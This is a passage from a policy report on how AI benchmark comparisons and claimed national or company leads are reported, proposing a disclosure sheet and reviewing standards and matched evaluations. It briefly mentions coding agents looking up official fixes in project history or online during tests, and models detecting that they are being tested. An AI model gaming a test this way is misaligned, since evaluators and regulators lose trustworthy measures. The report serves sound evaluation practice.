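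### Rules that depend on a comparison

Some rules give capability comparisons a legal or practical effect. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to having outside experts test their most advanced models for severe risks. A developer can skip this step if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are acceptable. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know the reference model's design and safeguards well, so it will often compare two of its own models.

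A company benefits from a high score in a launch table, but from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. A poor scaffold or a small token budget would make the new model look safer than it is, and a small benchmark could miss a real increase in a dangerous ability.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safety requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic's policy at the time contained a similar exception.

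A rival's lead in a launch table would not be enough to meet a condition that lets a company weaken its protections in response to a competitor. The company would need to know whether the rival's model had a particular dangerous ability and how well its safeguards worked, but most launch tables cover coding, mathematics and general knowledge. If the company overestimated the rival, it could weaken its own protections needlessly.

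### Whether a lead leaves room to slow down

In 2026 the size of the American lead also entered the debate over AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would agree on some kind of AI safety protocol, and that this was possible only because the US was ahead (Axios, *AI+ Government*). After K3's release, Axios presented the opposite concern, that tougher safety rules could slow American labs "just as China accelerates". *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground* (Hsiao, 2026) had linked safety to the American lead in June, after Zhipu narrowed the gap in cybersecurity.

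Officials who watch only the published lag between Chinese and American models can miss a shrinking American lead. The lag is usually measured by how long ago American labs had a model as good as China's best. Suppose China is 8 months behind, both countries progress at the same speed, and American labs then stop for 3 months. At the end of the pause, the best Chinese model still matches an American model from 8 months earlier, so the measured lag has not changed. But China now needs only 5 more months to match the best American model.

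The choice of benchmarks matters even more. If China were 2 months behind, as the benchmarks DeepSeek chose imply, it would take the lead during a 3-month pause.

Both calculations assume that Chinese labs would keep progressing at the same rate while American labs stopped. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. If that is correct, a pause in new American releases would slow Chinese labs too, and the lead would last longer than calculated. Chan considers this extraction, known as distillation, a serious problem but thinks it can improve a model only to a limited extent. If so, Chinese labs could keep advancing without new American models to copy.

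## What a comparable report has to disclose

A journalist checking a claimed lead often cannot find the settings behind the scores, but the developer that ran the tests has them on file. An eleven-line disclosure for each score would let readers spot most of the mismatches that produce false leads.

### A minimum reporting sheet

| Line | What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and access date | Exact version, reasoning setting, date of the test, service that ran the model | Crediting a product with the score of a version nobody can buy |
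| Questions | Version of the benchmark, number of questions run, reason for any omission | Comparing a score on 477 problems with one on 500 |
| Prompt | Full text, any solved examples, questions used to tune it | Mistaking better instructions for a better model |
| Attempts | Attempts per question and the rule for combining them | Comparing a vote of 64 answers with a single answer |
| Tools and scaffold | Name and version of the scaffold, tools, internet access, blocked sites | Mistaking better software, or an answer found online, for ability |
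| Machine limits | Memory, processors and time allowed per task | Counting a crashed machine as a wrong answer |
| Token budget and cost | Token limit, average use, cost per task | Mistaking a larger budget for a more capable model |
| Grader | Program or model used, its instructions, how often it agrees with people | Mistaking lenient marking for better answers |
| Uncertainty | Number of runs and an interval for the gap itself | Mistaking luck for a lead |
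| Source of rivals' figures | Who measured each figure, when and in what settings | Beating an outdated or badly run version of a rival |
| Choice of benchmarks | When and why the publisher chose them, and which results it left out | Mistaking a selection of wins for an overall lead |

An entry for two invented models could read:

> We tested the 3 November version of model A, set to high reasoning, on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. We ran the tests on 5–7 November through the developer's own service. The prompt is attached; we tuned it on other problems. The model had one attempt per problem, and we averaged the scores over five runs. It ran in mini-SWE-agent version 2 without internet access, with 16 GB of memory, four processors and 100 minutes per problem. The limit was 2 million tokens, and average use was 600,000 tokens, or $1.10. We graded the answers with the benchmark's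 own tests. Model A scored 76.0% and model B scored 73.1%, with a 95% interval for the gap of 0.4 to 5.4 points. We ran model B ourselves in the same settings. We chose this benchmark and six others on 1 October and publish all seven results.

The publisher has to fill in the sheet for every model in its table, including its rivals' models. If a rival never stated its token limit, "not stated" is a useful entry because readers then know that the limits may differ.

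The prompt line covers tuning because a developer that tries many prompts and publishes the best score benefits from luck, as does one that tests many variants on Arena. If 20 prompts are equally good and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best will score about 2.8 points above the average. One remedy is to tune on about 70% to 80% of a benchmark's questions and take the published score from the rest. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, suggests this approach.

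On a 500-question benchmark, that would leave only 100 to 150 questions for the final score. For a model that scores 75%, the standard error would rise from 1.9 percentage points to between 3.5 and 4.3. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. A developer with enough similar questions from elsewhere could tune on those and use all 500 for the final score.

### What existing standards require

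NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, covers many of these items but is written mainly for technical staff. CAISI's January 2026 announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary.

NIST's initial public draft of AI 800-2 asks evaluators to document their settings, measure uncertainty and qualify their claims. But it asks them only to "consider" reporting results for each question, and it lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that NIST treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models.

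The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to acknowledge readers without technical training, because evaluation results increasingly influence insurance and regulatory decisions. Those readers need to know what a result means as well as how the evaluator got it.

The international network published its guidance in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under the guidance, which builds on NIST's draft, evaluators should record the model version, the provider, the version of the testing code and all relevant settings, and keep complete logs, including those of any model that grades answers. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. Agent benchmarks now dominate launch announcements, so the guidance is least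 detailed where readers most need it. Because China is not a member of the network, the guidance is not an agreed standard for comparing American and Chinese models.

STREAM is a checklist for developers' model reports. Its first version covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, not the coding and mathematics scores that fill most vendor tables. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) applies it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so outsiders can use the checklist without a developer's help.

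*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common file format for evaluation results and a public collection of them. The format has fields for the prompt, the token limit and whether the developer or an outsider ran the test, and it can hold results for individual questions. If every publisher used it, software could find mismatched settings. However, a record can be valid and still leave most of those fields empty.

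The EU's code of practice goes further for the companies that sign it. The network notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. Internal validity means the result reflects what the evaluator set out to test rather than a fault in the procedure, and external validity means the result carries over to real use. These requirements apply only to tests for severe risks, so a company that signs the code can still publish a table of coding results that doesn't meet them.

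US state laws also focus on safety. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may remove trade secrets but must describe and justify what they remove. The law does not specify how to report prompts, attempts or token budgets.

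The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Readers therefore could not tell whether results under the framework would be comparable.

### How much publishers disclose now

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how often published results include even the most basic settings. They collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, they checked whether the record listed the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agent benchmarks, they also looked for the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

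At least one of these fields was missing in 96.5% of cases, and the token limit was missing in 95.6%. Benchmark documentation was also thin, with a median score equivalent to three completed fields out of 28 (10.7%). No benchmark's record linked to a plan registered before the test. Such a plan would have let readers check whether the publisher chose its benchmarks in advance.

Developers disclosed less than outside evaluators. In 180 cases where both had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic settings on average, and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6%.

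These figures probably overstate how much developers keep to themselves. Reuel and colleagues took many results from leaderboards and automatic converters, so the database may omit settings that were disclosed in a footnote or a long PDF. A missing temperature can also be legitimate, because evaluators cannot choose one for some reasoning models. But a reader who has to search several documents for each setting is unlikely to check a table of 20 rows.

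Outside checks are rare too. In the data, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. Reuel and colleagues counted disagreements in two ways, which gave very different rates. Scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairs with results from more than one party, but in 51.9% of the 181 groups in which different organisations had reported the same metric. The 5% threshold does not account for chance, so some of these differences mean little, especially on short tests.

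Reuel and colleagues also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. All the policy specialists wanted clear conclusions, because officials have little time to piece together technical details. The paper's website therefore has a summary view that reports a missing field in a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

### Fuller disclosure by developers

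Disclosure is the easiest remedy, since a developer can copy the settings from its own records and publish them on launch day. It has already helped rivals correct comparisons. For example, Anthropic was able to warn readers that OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified scores covered 477 problems because OpenAI had disclosed that number.

Disclosing test settings does not make them equal, and outsiders have to trust what the developer writes. Disclosure also helps only people who read past the headline figures, as the launch of Gemini Ultra showed.

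A developer that considers its prompts and scaffold trade secrets can also run the model in a public scaffold and publish both scores. Readers can then compare the public-scaffold score with those of other models, and the developer reveals only how much its own software helped.

### Matched runs by independent bodies

An independent evaluator can give every model the same settings. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety ran every model on 731 programming tasks in Terminus-2, a scaffold with only a command line. It allowed each task eight processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes.

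| Model | CAIS's score in Terminus-2 | Developer's own score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| Lead for Opus 4.6 | +6.2 | −4.3 |

GPT-5.4 leads in the companies' figures, but Opus 4.6 leads in the matched test by more than chance would usually produce. The matched test does not settle which model is better. CAIS also ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, where it scored 54.7%, only 2 points below Opus 4.6's result in Terminus-2, the shared scaffold. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 12.4 points lower in the shared scaffold. CAIS did not report a similar test of Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own software, so the fairest conclusion is that Opus 4.6 does better with a bare command line.

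Running the tests also revealed that agents could find the official fix in a project's saved history or download it from the internet, a flaw no score would have shown. CAIS hid the history and blocked the relevant sites, but warned that the benchmark's official version might still have the flaw. Two evaluators could therefore name the same benchmark and scaffold even though only one of them let its models look up the answers.

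Matched runs are expensive and slow. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis' index. At that rate, five runs of a 500-task benchmark would cost about $66,000 for one model. The results also tend to arrive after the first headlines, as they did for Kimi K3.

Some evaluators depend on AI developers, either for money, like Terminal-Bench's maintainers, or for early access to models, like METR. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published some of its pre-release assessments independently of the developers. Publishing independently limits a developer's control over the findings, but the evaluator still needs the developer's permission to access the next unreleased model.

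Government funding brings different interests. CAISI has been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center's duties include working with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI means superintelligence). An agency with that aim has good reason to publish enough for others to check its assessments of Chinese models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that every evaluator disclose such conflicts of interest.

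NIST is also setting up tests on data that developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will initially cover models that work with images and text, so it will not soon replace vendors' tables for coding agents.

### Publishing results for each question

A developer that has run a benchmark already knows which questions its model got right, so publishing that list takes little time or money. With the lists for two models, readers can properly calculate the error in the gap between the models' scores, which they cannot do from the two totals alone.

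Publishing per-problem results would also let readers correct mismatched comparisons. With Anthropic's result for each SWE-bench problem, anyone could calculate Claude Opus 4.1's score on the same 477 problems that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Readers could also remove problems later found to be faulty. Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 problems and model B solves 395. An audit then finds 50 faulty problems, of which A had solved 25 and B had solved 10. On the remaining 450, B is ahead, with 85.6% to A's 83.3%.

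Full logs record everything the model read, wrote and did. Princeton researchers used transcripts of τ-bench customer-service conversations to check whether agents had followed the rules. They found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model, which the final scores would not have shown. Logs can also show when an agent looked up an answer.

Publishing logs exposes the test questions. ISED warns that developers can use released questions to generate similar training material, so evaluators have to withhold much of a test to keep it useful. Logs also contain the model's writing, which competitors could use for distillation.

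Publishing a list of question numbers marked right or wrong avoids most of the risk of exposing a test, because it reveals neither the questions nor the answers. Evaluators can share other details selectively. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information from biological safety tests into three levels. The public gets benchmark results and the study's limitations, trusted organisations get detailed methods, and private datasets stay with the smallest group. The same arrangement would work for a private coding test, with an outside auditor checking the tasks.

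The three remedies fix different faults. A developer can supply the sheet and the list of right and wrong answers on launch day, but neither removes a difference in settings. Matched runs remove that difference, and their cost is easiest to justify when a government or a large buyer plans to act on the result.

### Whether a fixed standard would be gamed or outdated

ISED supports more standardised reporting but warns that overly rigid rules could encourage gaming. NIST has also moved towards flexibility. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that helps organisations design their own assessments instead of relying on one test for everyone.

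With a fixed set of benchmarks, developers would train for those tests, and the best models would soon reach the maximum score. This is a strong objection to fixing the benchmarks, but it is much weaker against a reporting sheet, which leaves evaluators free to choose any test and settings. A developer could still give its own model ten times the budget of a competitor's, but it would have to disclose both budgets.

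Developers could still game the sheet by writing "standard settings" or "default prompt" on every line, so the rule should require values, the full text of prompts and a reason for withholding anything secret. A developer could also truthfully disclose that it used the one token budget at which its model wins. Reporting scores over a range of budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, would make this cherry-picking harder. Reuel and colleagues give no grades or pass marks for completeness, which gives developers less reason to fill in fields just to score well.

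The sheet will need new lines as testing changes. A line for scaffolds would have mattered little in the 2023 dispute over MMLU, but it is essential for agents. The sheet will probably also need a line for whether the model detected that it was being tested, which the international network already asks evaluators to report when the model's output mentions it. Numbering the versions would show readers which questions a publisher had to answer at the time.

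### The sheet applied to CAISI's DeepSeek V4 report

CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 provides much more information than most launch tables:

| Line | Disclosed | Withheld or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and access date | Models and reasoning levels; April 2026; the type of chips that ran V4 | Exact test dates and version identifiers |
| Questions | Names of nine benchmarks; V4's hacking score is an estimate from a subset | PortBench's private tasks and their number; size of the subset; results for the other benchmarks behind the rating |
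| Prompt | V4's system prompt followed DeepSeek's advice | Text of the prompts |
| Attempts | Scores are shares of tasks solved, with an exception noted for ARC-AGI-2 | Attempts per task |
| Tools and scaffold | The ReAct agent in Inspect, a public testing program, for all agent tests | List of tools; internet access |
| Machine limits | None | Memory, processors and time for each task |
| Token budget and cost | Budgets for three agent benchmarks; token prices; relative costs on seven benchmarks | Scores at other budgets |
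| Grader | None | Grading method, including for open-ended science problems |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for the overall ratings | Intervals for single benchmarks and for the 8 months; results for each question |
| Source of rivals' figures | CAISI's own tests, with DeepSeek's figures shown separately | Dates of the rivals' tests |
| Choice of benchmarks | Chosen before the results; equal weight for each of five domains | A dated public record of that choice |

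Readers need to know how many tasks PortBench has to judge V4's 44% against Claude Opus 4.6's 60%. If models either pass or fail each task, that gap is larger than chance would usually produce with 100 tasks, but not with 50. CAISI has a good reason to keep the tasks themselves private, but disclosing the number would not help anyone cheat.

The meaning of those two percentages is also unclear. CAISI describes the scores in its table as the share of tasks solved, but mentions in its discussion of costs that PortBench has "continuous scoring", which gives partial credit. A model that scored 44% may have solved 44% of the tasks or done part of the work on many more. CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench and a fuller account of its method, which could answer both questions.

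CAISI controlled the scaffold and token budgets, so different agent software is unlikely to explain the gap, but readers cannot rule out problems with grading or machine limits from the published details. They also cannot recalculate the rating with different weights, because CAISI based it on 16 benchmarks but published results for only nine.

### Wording for strong, moderate and weak evidence

Evidence that one lab leads can be stronger than evidence of how far ahead it is. An official or journalist should rate the support for each claim separately, and state the kind of task and the date in both.

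Evidence is strong when the main settings match, the gap is clearly larger than chance, and parties with opposing interests agree on the direction. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored higher than V4 on eight benchmarks and equalled it on the ninth. DeepSeek also estimated that its model was behind. A journalist could write:

> The best American models were ahead of DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. A US agency found this across five kinds of task, and DeepSeek also estimated that its model was behind.

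Evidence is moderate when a careful test supports the claim but the result depends on one evaluator, one scaffold or one selection of benchmarks. CAISI's 8 months belongs here, because DeepSeek's choice of tests implies a much smaller lag:

> "A US agency estimates that DeepSeek V4 was about 8 months behind. Other tests suggest a shorter gap."

CAIS's programming results call for similar caution:

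> "Claude Opus 4.6 solved more programming tasks than GPT-5.4 when both used the same simple software. The companies' own figures show the opposite."

Evidence is weak when important settings differ or are missing, or when the gap is within the measurement error. On agent benchmarks, Anthropic's 3-point threshold is a useful guide. For GPT-5's 0.4-point advantage over Claude Opus 4.1, suitable wording would be:

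OpenAI and Anthropic report almost the same score on a programming test. They did not use exactly the same problems, so the scores do not show which model is better.
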